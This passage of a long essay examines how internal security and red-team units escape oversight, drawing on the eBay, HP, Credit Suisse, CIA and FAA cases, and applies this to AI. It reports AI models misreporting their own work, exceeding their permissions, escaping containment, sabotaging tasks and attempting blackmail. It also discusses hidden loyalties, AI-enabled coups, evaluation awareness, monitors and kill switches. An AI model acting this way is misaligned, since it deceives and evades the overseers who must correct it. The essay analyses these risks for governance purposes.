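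FINMA concluded that the bank's own inquiry had long failed to establish the full scale of the surveillance, and that the bank had given the public and the regulator some incomplete or inaccurate information. Finance Magnates' *FINMA Concludes Proceedings in $10b 'Greensill' Case against Credit Suisse* reports that the bank had at first blamed rogue employees. An internal inquiry is unlikely to reconstruct decisions that nobody wrote down, especially when some of the people who made them are still in charge.

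The regulator reprimanded two people in writing and opened proceedings against three more, without naming any of them. It also required the chief executive and the chair of the board to both approve any observation, and to do so on record. The executive board must keep the directors informed about important governance matters, and the bank must keep a record of business messages.

The rogue-employee explanation would make this a case of self-direction, but it fails for any surveillance that executives knew about in advance. Capture is also hard to show. Bouée said he worried that Khan would recruit the bank's staff for UBS, which is an ordinary business concern even if having him followed was a bad way to address it. But the press gave much attention to a personal quarrel between Khan and Thiam. A written reason from the time might have helped to show whether the surveillance served the company's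 interest or an executive's grudge. Without one, the question will probably stay open.

### The CIA and the Senate Intelligence Committee, 2009 to 2015

In March 2009 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the CIA, told the agency that it would review the detention and interrogation programme that followed the September 11 attacks. The CIA agreed to show committee staff millions of unredacted documents, but only in one of its buildings and on RDINet, a network that it owned and ran. The staff kept their notes and drafts of their report on a separate drive on that network.

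The two sides never signed an agreement about who could look at that drive. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) traces the negotiation through letters from June 2009. The committee asked that only CIA technicians have access, and that they not copy or share what they saw. CIA Director Leon Panetta replied that other staff assigned to the project would also need access, for example to load documents. Both sides wanted to get started and left the remaining problems for later.

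In May 2010, the CIA removed 926 documents from the committee's side of the network without asking. The agency said it had put them there by mistake, before checking them for legal privilege. The White House agreed with the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, that the CIA should not have removed them without notifying the Senate.

The searches that caused the scandal took place in January 2014. CIA staff working on the review suspected that the committee had obtained internal summaries, written for Panetta, that the agency regarded as privileged. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), one agency lawyer then decided unilaterally that there was legal authority to search the committee's drive, and another had three technicians access it on three occasions between January 9 and 12.

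The lawyers also asked the CIA's computer-monitoring team for data on what the committee's staff had been doing, and told the team that John Brennan, by then the director, had ordered the request. The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found no evidence that Brennan had ordered the request or known about it.

Brennan learned of the monitoring review on January 14 and ordered a stop to all investigation. The next day he told Feinstein that her staff had improperly accessed agency documents, and proposed a joint forensic review, which the committee declined. The CIA's Office of Security then asked Brennan's office for permission to proceed alone, and started without waiting for an answer. It ran a keyword search on all the emails that the committee's majority staff had on the network and read some of them. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) adds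 that the Office of Security was unaware of Brennan's order, so it may have acted out of confusion rather than defiance.

In February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible computer crimes. He had earlier recused himself from the subject and knew few of the details. He relied on the Office of Security, which had relied on the two lawyers, and the office's own search didn't support what they had told it. Three parts of the agency appeared to agree because two of them were repeating what the first had said. The inspector general found no factual basis for the accusation.

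In July 2014 the CIA Office of Inspector General concluded that the two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the drive, or caused others to, and that the technicians had not been candid in interviews. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, as Dilanian reported, and set up an accountability board under former senator Evan Bayh to decide what should happen to the five.

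Bayh's board disagreed with the inspector general. It found, in a report quoted by The Verge, that the five had "acted reasonably to investigate a potential security breach", and it recommended no punishment. In January 2015 the CIA announced that it had accepted the board's recommendations.

The two reviews agreed about most of the events but differed over whether a clear rule limited the CIA's access to the committee's drive. The inspector general read the 2009 letters as a common understanding that only technicians could enter the drive, and only to run the network. The CIA board found a general working arrangement with no clear limits on access and no shared idea of what to do about a suspected security breach. It also pointed out that such searches were common, that committee staff had sometimes asked for them, and that every login displayed a warning that the system might be monitored.

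The board had a fair point about the missing agreement. But a search that a Senate staffer requests to find a missing document is a weak precedent for one that the CIA carries out secretly to catch the staffer. The missing agreement also doesn't explain why the lawyers said Brennan had directed their request. And Brennan, whose agency was accused, had chosen Bayh to lead the board.

The lawyers' conduct looks like self-direction from inside the CIA, since they claimed an authority the director hadn't given them. From the Senate's side it looks more like capture, because people with security access used that access to protect the agency against its overseer. Neither review examined the conduct of the committee's staff, so it remains unclear whether the staff had obtained the summaries improperly.

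### Comparing the cases

| | eBay | Hewlett-Packard | Credit Suisse | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gave the order** | Executives demanded a result; the head of security planned the campaign | The chair of the board ordered the inquiry; who approved the deception is disputed | Varying groups, some including executive board members | Two agency lawyers, then the Office of Security |
| **What was written down** | Violent texts, a false threat report, WhatsApp messages that the team tried to delete | Candid company emails | Very little; one altered invoice | Letters but no signed agreement; system logs |
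| **Who was kept ignorant** | The legal department and the contractor | Most of the directors | Some executives, and for a time the regulator | The director, at first, and the Senate committee |
| **Who discovered it** | The victims and local police | A director who was a target | An executive who was a target | The director, who told the committee |
| **Who was punished** | Seven security workers convicted; one executive dismissed for cause | Three outside investigators convicted; chair and senior staff left | Two people reprimanded, three more under proceedings; executives left | Nobody |
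| **What structure changed** | Outside monitor; ethics officer with a line to the audit committee | Ethics officer oversees investigations; chief executive also became chair | Chief executive and chair must approve surveillance | No new reporting line; the agency accepted its board's recommendations |

No board of directors or regulator found the misconduct through routine checks in any of these cases. At the three companies, a target noticed something or refused to let the matter drop. At the CIA, the director found out within days, and the committee learned of it from him when he accused its staff.

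Lawyers and ethics officers did not reliably prevent the misconduct. HP's director of ethics ran the leak inquiry, and CIA lawyers ordered the searches of the Senate's drive. But eBay's legal department helped expose the campaign. The difference seems to be that eBay's lawyers had no part in the operation they were investigating.

Capture explains more of the eBay case than of the others, because the executives' hostility is well documented. The CIA case has the clearest evidence of self-direction, at least as far as the director is concerned. The HP and Credit Suisse cases are harder to classify. HP's emails show that people below Dunn knew about the ruse, but they don't establish what she understood, and there are hardly any documents in the Credit Suisse case. Three of the routes out of control described earlier recur in these cases: vague orders, secrecy, and a unit that knows more than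 its overseers. Nothing suggests that any of these units blackmailed its superiors.

Punishment was uneven and tended to fall on the people who carried out the work. Baugh was sentenced to 57 months in prison, while Wenig paid $3 million to the Steiners and to charity, less than a tenth of his severance. Executives who expect to be treated like Wenig have less reason than their staff to worry about getting caught, and they are also the ones who can offer protection.

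Credit Suisse's new rule, under which the chief executive and the chair must both approve surveillance in writing, makes it harder for superiors to avoid knowing what their staff are doing, but it does little to stop superiors who know and approve. Had the CIA had such a rule, the director alone would have had to sign, because the agency has no chair. Brennan would probably have refused, since he stopped the searches as soon as he heard of them. At eBay, Wenig would have had to sign a plan to follow two journalists, and might well have refused. But at HP the chair wanted the inquiry and the chief executive knew about it, so both might have signed.

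An ethics officer who can report to the audit committee, as at eBay and HP, could help in that situation if the officer hears about the operation and the committee's members aren't behind it. Neither company's records can show whether the new reporting line works, because nobody can count the improper investigations it may have prevented.

A larger problem with learning from these cases is that only exposed misconduct can be studied. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all improper operations are clumsy and half are careful, and that outsiders discover 50% of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Clumsy operations will then make up about 91% of the known cases (0.50 ÷ 0.55). Anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that nearly all improper operations involve clumsy behavior, such as mailing cockroaches or driving conspicuous rental cars.

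The victims are also unrepresentative. They were journalists, company directors, a senior banker and a Senate committee, all of whom had lawyers, readers or legal powers of their own. A junior engineer whose messages an investigator reads without cause has none of these and will usually never find out. The four cases are good evidence of how such failures happen but very poor evidence of how often, because nobody has a matching sample of units that faced the same pressures and refused.

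## How red-team findings are softened, ignored or acted on

eBay's security team and the CIA's lawyers did things that nobody should have done. A red team can fail more quietly. It finds a real weakness and reports it, and nothing changes, or the board hears about a smaller problem than the one the team found. A superior can bring this about without forbidding a single test.

### Target, access and time

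Suppose a developer's red team wants to test whether a new model, working as an agent for customers, takes unauthorized actions. The launch manager suspects that it does. Refusing the test would leave a record and invite questions, so the manager asks the team to look at fraud first, which is also a real problem. The team spends the whole month on fraud and produces a respectable list of findings, but none of them concern unauthorized actions.

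If the team does examine permissions, it needs logs of what the model did. Testers who can only exchange messages with the model can't check its account of its own work. The developer can have good reasons to refuse access, because each additional person with the logs could leak them, and this makes a refusal hard to challenge.

Lack of time also limits testing, though the clearest figures concern outside evaluators rather than a developer's own staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release. It got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more days are often needed. Internal teams can presumably start earlier, while the model is still in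 development, but the launch date limits them too.

A short test also tends to produce a report with fewer findings. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions once in every 1,000 tasks and the team can run 100 tasks a day. The team has an 86% chance of seeing this at least once in 20 days (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), but only a 33% chance in four days (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). So about two times in three, a team that tests for four days will truthfully report that it saw no such behavior, and a director who doesn't ask how many tasks it ran will take that as good news.

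### The rules of the exercise

Every exercise needs rules, if only to keep people safe, and whoever writes the rules influences the result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1982. Attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop them. The attackers may use only the number of people, the weapons and the tactics in an official description of the threat.

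The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how the NRC revised that description in 2003. According to its report, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC's threat analysts dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected, partly over the cost of defending against them. The commissioners then removed two more. NRC officials said that the analysts had reconsidered the intelligence and that private guards can be expected to do only so much. The details were secret, so the public couldn't tell which weapons had been left out of the test a plant passed.

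GAO's staff also watched three inspections. Plants learned the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the mock attack typically began soon after the start of the agreed period. During a safety tour before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers had chosen. Plants supplied the referees, and one plant used volunteers with no background in security. Exercises ended as soon as the guards won, so they didn't test the inner defences. Industry representatives wanted the NRC to let the attackers continue, so not every lenient rule was meant to please the plants.

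An AI model may recognize that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If so, a rule that makes a test look artificial has much the same effect as warning guards before a security test. A manager could impose such a rule for reasons of cost or safety without thinking of it as advance notice.

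### Attackers and guards from one company

In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the owners of nuclear plants, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. By the Project On Government Oversight's count, Wackenhut also guarded 30 of the country's 64 nuclear plants, so its attackers would often face its own guards. Wackenhut might lose a customer if its attackers did their job well.

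GAO director Jim Wells presented the agency's assessment to a House subcommittee in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Wells, 2004). He said the company's ties to the industry raised questions about the attackers' independence, and he had little confidence that a force set up this way would try hard to find weaknesses.

In an earlier, similar exercise in June 2003, Wackenhut guards at Oak Ridge, a government nuclear site in Tennessee, had scored unusually well. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the Energy Department's inspector general later called the drills "tainted and unreliable" because two of the company's supervisors had seen computer simulations of the attacks a day early. Wells mentioned further allegations, some going back to the mid-1980s, that guards had disabled the sensors that registered hits and put extra people on duty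 for tests.

*Homeland Security* (House Committee on Government Reform, 2005), the transcript of the same hearing, records the industry's reply. Marvin Fertel of NEI said that the three people running the attack team had special-forces backgrounds, had never worked for the industry and wanted to win. The NRC devised the attacks, and the guards didn't know the plan. Fertel added that the US Army uses its own soldiers in war games rather than bringing in the Russians, and that plant workers would be the first to die in a real attack. He said "I think human beings cheat" when a congressman pressed him on whether Wackenhut would.

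Much of this is fair, and the former soldiers' professional pride may well have mattered more than their employer's finances. The army comparison is weaker, because an army doesn't lose a contract when the soldiers playing the enemy win.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for some separation between the mock attackers and the guards they tested, and the Nuclear Energy Institute made three promises. The attackers' manager would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its nuclear guard division. Some attackers would come from plants guarded by Wackenhut's competitors, and no attacker would take part in an exercise at the plant where they normally worked.

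Two years later, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General examined the arrangement in *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). Its investigators called these steps reasonable and saw no sign of cheating in the exercises they observed at three plants. But they could not rule out that the two sides of the company exchanged information, and the NRC could not enforce the promises because they were voluntary. NEI could check the home-plant rule against a list of names, but its security director admitted that NEI had to take the chief executive's word on the reporting line.

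Even if Wackenhut followed the new reporting line, it only moved the conflict of interest up to the chief executive, whose company was paid both to stage the attacks and to guard against them. In March 2006 the manager of the attackers took an operations job elsewhere in the company. Anyone who expects to make such a move has a reason not to embarrass future colleagues.

The NRC could have used attackers from the Department of Energy, which had offered in writing in June 2003 to supply them, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of the paper that set out the commissioners' choices. The department would probably have hired the attackers from a Wackenhut subsidiary, though one that guarded no commercial plants. The industry had worried that a single permanent team would become too good and exceed the official threat. That worry is reasonable for companies that have to pass the test, but it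 is also a good reason not to let them choose the testers.

Despite these flaws, the exercises could still produce results. The testers had the backing of a regulator, the NRC, which could insist on repairs and return to check them. At one plant that GAO's staff visited, attackers got into the protected area in all three scenarios, and the auditors thought the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". NRC inspectors stayed until the owner had installed more equipment, and the NRC scheduled a second inspection. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements in the next six months, and the plant passed the second inspection.

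### A report that nobody had to answer

Editing can soften red-team findings. For example, "The model misreported its actions in 3% of tasks" might become "some inaccuracy in status updates", with the figure in an appendix. A superior can defend each edit as a matter of tone, and the testers may accept them all to get the report out. But even blunt wording doesn't help much if the report's readers don't have to reply.

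The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight agents travelled to airports and tried to get fake bombs past security, disguising them as a real attacker would. Local FAA inspectors also ran tests, but under FAA rules written partly to be fair to airlines, they placed the fake bombs where X-ray operators could easily see them.

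After September 11, 2001, Bogdan Dzakovic, an agent on the FAA's red team, complained to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government employees. He alleged that FAA managers had deliberately suppressed the team's results to protect the airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) sent the findings to the president.

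The inspector general found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. FAA headquarters received the reports but did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. It sent airlines letters of correction but did not routinely show them to the red team or to the local offices responsible for following up. The investigators concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public, but they did not find deliberate suppression.

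Dzakovic disputed that. A red team that isn't told what happens to its findings can't tell whether they were acted on or buried. In Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed the fake bomb in 13 suitcases, and a few months later in another 18. Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of aviation security, then ended the project, which was meant to cover 60. To Dzakovic this looked like a cover-up. The inspector general said that managers had expected bad results and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. FAA staff in Europe had also retrained the screeners after the tests, but nobody told the red team.

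Another dispute concerned advance notice. In August 1999 the team's manager, Leo Boivin, told agents to contact local FAA security managers before testing a certain type of explosives detector. Boivin said this prevented wasted trips to machines that were out of order. The inspector general found the explanation plausible and noted that failure rates rose slightly afterwards. Dzakovic replied that most agents had ignored the instruction and that the test objects had become harder to spot. If he was right, comparing the failure rates is nearly useless. The instruction broke the team's written guidelines, but Boivin had written them and was entitled to change them, which he did by email.

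Elaine Kaplan, who led the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, thought intent mattered less than the result, since aviation security suffered whether the findings were suppressed or neglected. Neglect may be the more worrying explanation for anyone designing a red team. Suppression requires someone to give an improper order, which a witness might report, but findings can be neglected simply because no one has the job of responding to them.

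The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over the testing. Its head, James Loy, wrote that the old system had sent reports to headquarters "that were never acted upon", and said that the TSA now tracked each recommendation and chased late replies. Loy also kept every former red-team member out of the new testing programme, and Dzakovic complained of getting make-work instead. Kaplan objected that the investigation had blamed managers above the team, and that Loy hadn't said what happened to any of them. Excluding the people who had found the problem may have discouraged their successors from reporting what they found.

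### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Someone has to decide whether to fix a weakness or accept the risk. Accepting some risk is unavoidable because no model is free of faults, but it matters a great deal whether the person who accepts it also gains from the launch. The NRC could demand repairs from a nuclear plant's owner, whereas OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-6.1 Astra, which it would have sold, was fit to sell.

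OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. It had improved in other ways, and was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

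OpenAI gave up a product because of what its internal testers found, which is good evidence that internal testing can override a launch plan. The testers may not have called themselves a red team, but they did the same kind of work. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, when having less to show would be awkward.

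There is much less evidence about who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* attributes the decision to OpenAI, as Rai does, and neither names a person or committee. Jain explained the decision in public, but that doesn't establish whether Jain could have stopped the launch alone or had to persuade the chief executive. The distinction matters because persuasion, unlike a veto, depends on the executive's other concerns.

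In September 2026 OpenAI's executives had plenty of reasons to be open to persuasion. Two of the company's models had escaped containment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after another incident. Cancelling may also have done OpenAI little harm, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and had told reporters that others would follow soon.

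The kind of fault probably mattered too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI announced on September 3 that GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said the model could find new flaws in secure systems and develop attacks on them without human help. A developer can try to manage a dangerous skill with safeguards and restrictions on customers. But a model that misreports its own work is a worse product for everyone who pays for it, so the safety staff and the sales staff had some of the same reasons to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. A red team's authority would face a harder test if the finding concerned a small chance of great harm to people who aren't customers, and the launch were worth billions.

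### How close a red team should be

The FAA case is an argument for keeping testers at a distance from the people whose work they test. Inspectors who dealt with the airlines every day ran the easy tests, and the travelling team ran the hard ones. Testers who share an office and a bonus scheme with the people building a model may come to think of the launch as their own and start describing the model's faults more kindly without being told to.

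The argument for close ties between red teams and the organisations they test is that testers need to know what they are testing. The NRC (2004) defended the Wackenhut contract by arguing that the company's familiarity with nuclear plants should make its people better attackers. The agency's staff had also originally imagined attackers who would serve for two or three years and then return to their own plants to train the guards, which a team with no ties to the plants could hardly do. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess.

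For AI models this argument is quite strong. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.1 Astra was partly a comparison with the previous model, which would have been hard to make without similar tests of that model and a record of what each model did. An outsider with four days may spend the first two learning how the system works. Outside assessors also have to ask for access that internal staff may already have.

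A red team can work closely with engineers without depending on the executive who wants to launch their system. Someone else can set the team's budget, protect its head and receive its full reports. The Pentagon has taken this idea further with an independent testing office. The nuclear industry's home-plant rule was a more modest version. It let the industry use attackers who knew nuclear plants without making them defeat their own coworkers, and an outsider could check compliance with a list of names.

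How much independence is worthwhile for a red team depends on why faults go unfixed. If testers keep missing faults, they probably need more time and better access. The FAA's red-team agents found failures year after year, but more independence or expertise would not have helped them much while nobody at headquarters had to reply in writing.

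## What changes when AI systems do the security work

The agents on the FAA's red team knew what the team had found, and one of them took the matter to an outside agency. AI developers are giving this kind of work to models, which do it much faster, but fewer people then know the results.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will "soon drive most security work". Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, then set its own automated red team the same tasks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. By January 2027, the company also wants a system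 that can investigate, with little or no human involvement, attacks by customers.

A red team that works this quickly would suffer less from short deadlines like SecureBio's, but someone would still have to decide what the system tests and who reads the results.

### A ChatGPT that looks for leakers

In early 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, relying on one unnamed source, reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder, staff feed in the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. The system can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It finds files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

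This produces a list of people who could have leaked the information. If one of 200 employees with access to a file leaked it, the list includes 199 innocent people. The leaker may also be missing from the list. At HP the leak came from a private strategy meeting, which a director could describe from memory without opening a file.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder speculates that it is linked to an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented. The story appeared before OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, so it can't show whether the tool played any part in those dismissals.

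The limits on the tool's use matter more than its success rate, and even less is known about them. The Decoder does not report who may run a search, whether anyone outside the security team has to approve it, or whether the system records each request. It is also unclear whether the tool skips messages to lawyers, regulators or the company's own directors. OpenAI may have strict rules on all of this. If it doesn't, an executive could use the existing tool to find out which employees have been talking to the board.

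### Cheap searches and few witnesses

Human investigators find insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to an OpenAI advertisement quoted in MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. If 200 people had access to a leaked document and each wrote 3,000 messages that month, an investigator who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. In practice, the investigator would start with a few people and need a reason for choosing them. A model can search everyone's messages, so nobody has to give a reason for suspecting anyone in particular.

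An improper operation also needs fewer people. Suppose each person asked to take part independently has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is 64% if the operation needs 20 people (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only 14% if it needs three. In the deterrence condition, p falls because fewer people could tell an overseer.

Human colleagues don't decide independently of one another, and they object less often than one might hope. Their refusal was a weak check at both eBay and HP, so replacing staff who would have obeyed anyway with AI systems may not weaken that check much. Staff such as Baugh were more useful as witnesses afterwards than as a check at the time.

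A model can also refuse an order if its developer has trained it to. But copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so 20 copies provide far fewer than 20 independent chances of an objection.

Automation could also make misconduct easier to prove. Credit Suisse's managers left few records of their decisions, but when an executive types a request into a search tool, the system can store the request and everything it searched. The record only helps if neither the executive nor a head of security who depends on the executive can delete it.

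An executive will find it harder to buy silence from an AI system than from the supervisor in Tirole's model, because the system has no salary or career and can't be won over with a promotion. But an executive who controls the system's instructions can instead leave an awkward subject out of the test. Control over the system's instructions and permissions then matters more than the power to dismiss the head of the unit, and an organisation chart is unlikely to show who has that control.

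Directors could use the same technology to watch the investigators. A director who can't make sense of a search log could have a model compare every search with the case meant to justify it. Police-patrol oversight would then take much less work. But executives start with an advantage, because they already control the records and models that directors have to ask for.

### From coups to leak inquiries

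In 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important limit on power. If AI could replace those people, a small group or even one person might be able to seize a country.

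The April 2025 paper is about AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which was far beyond what existed at the time. Its main concern is abuse by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Applying its argument to leak inquiries and red teams is an inference. The abuses there are much smaller and need much less capable AI, since finding out who has been emailing a director doesn't require superhuman strategic ability.

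One concern is that institutions will openly build AI systems to obey whoever is in charge. In one hypothetical scenario, a company creates an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity. The system later carries out legal but unethical orders that help someone prepare a coup.

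The same problem could arise in a security unit's routine work. Employers can often legally search messages on their own systems, so an AI system that checks only whether an order is legal might well help an executive find out who has been giving the board information. A human investigator might at least ask what the search was for.

**Hidden loyalty.** A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are most likely to create one. In its account, a chief executive has an obedient AI workforce build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to later generations and eventually to military systems.

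By extension, a monitoring system could report faithfully on everyone except the chief executive, or an automated red team could leave certain findings out of its reports to the board. Like the owner in Tirole's model, the directors would not know what had been withheld. Anyone looking for evidence of tampering would also naturally turn to the security unit, so a chief executive who had captured the unit would have disabled one of the main checks.

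**Exclusive access.** The authors expect companies to restrict access to their most powerful models as those models become more dangerous. But they think chief executives could demand unmonitored access, perhaps by arguing that it would make them more productive. An executive with a much better model than the directors have could out-plan them and hide how capable the company's systems are.

A company's head of security might also have exclusive access to powerful hacking abilities. Forethought recommends that these abilities go first to those who secure critical systems, including at AI developers, with several parties monitoring their use. This makes sense for defense, but without the monitoring, the security unit would have tools that none of its overseers could match or fully understand. That would make it easier for the unit to direct itself, even if the chief executive had no improper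 aims.

### Safeguards and their costs

Forethought wants developers to write rules against these abuses into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and to train the models to follow them. One suggested rule, which closely fits security units, is that a company's AI systems should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders.

This rule would be hard to apply to a single request, because a search for someone who sold secrets to a rival can cover the same files as a search for someone who warned a director. The paper acknowledges that misuse can resemble legitimate work and that some patterns appear only over many sessions. It suggests allowing some ambiguous requests but logging them, then comparing them with the requester's official duties. For leak inquiries, this would mean tying each search to an open case and having someone outside the investigation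 check that the case was real.

They also recommend dividing model development among several teams, requiring more than one person's permission for sensitive access, and having independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. A red team would then try to defeat these safeguards. They say security must be robust even against senior executives. That standard is hard for a security unit to meet when the chief executive can dismiss its head, and software can't protect the person who has to review the chief executive's logs.

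Anthropic used to review samples of its training data for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, its document on how the model should behave. It stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that other checks had missed. A recent re-run also found nothing. That is a sensible reason to drop a check for mistakes, which this one mostly seems to have been. But a check for deliberate tampering may be worth keeping even if it never finds any, because it can discourage people from trying.

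The hardest trade-off is how widely to share powerful AI systems. Sharing them with directors, employees, auditors and government bodies makes it harder for one leader to gain an overwhelming advantage, but it also gives spies and thieves more people to target. Forethought advises against giving a single actor exclusive access and against making every dangerous ability public. It recommends sharing such abilities with several trusted groups, or at least letting those groups monitor their use.

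For a leak-tracing tool, monitoring is the better option. If every director could run searches, more people could read employees' messages, and some would have their own reasons for wanting to. The HP inquiry began with the chair of the board. A record of the searches would let independent directors question the investigators without running searches themselves.

### Could an executive keep it secret?

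In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson agreed with host Daniel Filan that a company would find it hard to hide a secret loyalty in a model. Employees might test the model, or someone might look through the training records. Even if nobody noticed at first, better tests might expose the scheme years later, provided someone had kept a copy of the model. The risk of getting caught might therefore deter a chief executive for a long time. A head of state, by contrast, could openly demand loyal systems and claim a legitimate reason.

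Employees also talk, and Davidson thought that a company which told its staff about a coup and asked them to keep quiet would soon regret it. This is reassuring only while the company still needs many people to build its models, and he argues that automation will reduce that number.

Rival companies' models could provide another check. Davidson suggested having models from two separate developers examine each other for hidden loyalties, since tampering by one developer would be no reason to suspect the other of it. A company could also have a competitor's model review its security unit, but that would give a rival its most sensitive records, and few companies would agree to it without a trusted intermediary.

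Filan also suggested that an executive who had taught a model to deceive everyone else might reasonably worry that it was deceiving the executive too. Davidson wasn't convinced that this would stop a plot, because the company could have better tests than outsiders, but he agreed that companies with this worry would be more cautious.

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10% and called the number "very made up". The estimate shows how seriously he takes the risk but is too rough for more precise use.

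These objections are fairly strong when the concern is a plot to take over a country, which would require tampering with models and keeping it secret for years. They are much weaker when the concern is misuse of a leak-tracing tool, because an executive can order a search under the company's ordinary rules and call it a leak inquiry, and rival companies would have no way of knowing. Forethought's argument may therefore be most useful to boards as a warning about abuses much less serious than a coup.

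Employees might be tempted to take their own precautions. Filan asked about a worker who secretly adds a rule against coups to a model. Davidson was uneasy because this so closely resembles adding a secret loyalty, and he thought company processes should prevent both. Even with a good motive, the worker would also be acting on their own authority.

### When the insider is a model

Insider-risk teams were created to monitor people, but AI models now have access to many of the systems those people use. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo to the US government, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies should extend their insider-risk programmes to AI. Most of the authors work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models.

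The memo defines an insider risk as authorized access combined with actions that could do harm, whether or not the insider intends it. Models can meet both conditions, but many government rules define an insider as a "person" or "personnel" and so may not cover them. The memo cites experiments in which models sabotaged work, attempted blackmail or lied about what they had done. According to the memo, behavior in such staged tests doesn't necessarily predict what models will do in ordinary use. The Hugging Face break-in, however, was real and happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills.

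Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models before giving them access, monitor them continuously and define disqualifying behavior in advance. If a model showed that behavior, the agency would contain it, revoke its access and hold a formal review. Human suspects are treated similarly, but an agency can first test a model with thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, which it could hardly do with an employee.

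The memo is about government, so it leaves open who would run such a programme inside an AI company. None of the candidates is ideal. The security department knows how to control access and preserve evidence, but may not understand why a model behaved as it did. Alignment researchers may understand the behaviour better, but they could be judging a model they helped train. The research department loses time whenever someone stops a job, so it may be reluctant to stop one.

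When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The FAA's managers never faced such a deadline. However, the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks, so an executive under pressure to launch could see it as an obvious place to cut.

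OpenAI can enforce a pause through Control Room, which tracks research jobs and cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system also stops models if the system itself fails. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a monitoring system can order a stop without waiting for a person. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many of the alerts were false. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how readily staff stop jobs.

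Control Room also gives somebody power over the red team, which needs models to keep running while it tests them. An executive who could order a stop could interrupt an inconvenient test and call it a precaution. The record that protects employees from improper searches would also help here if it showed who stopped which job and why.

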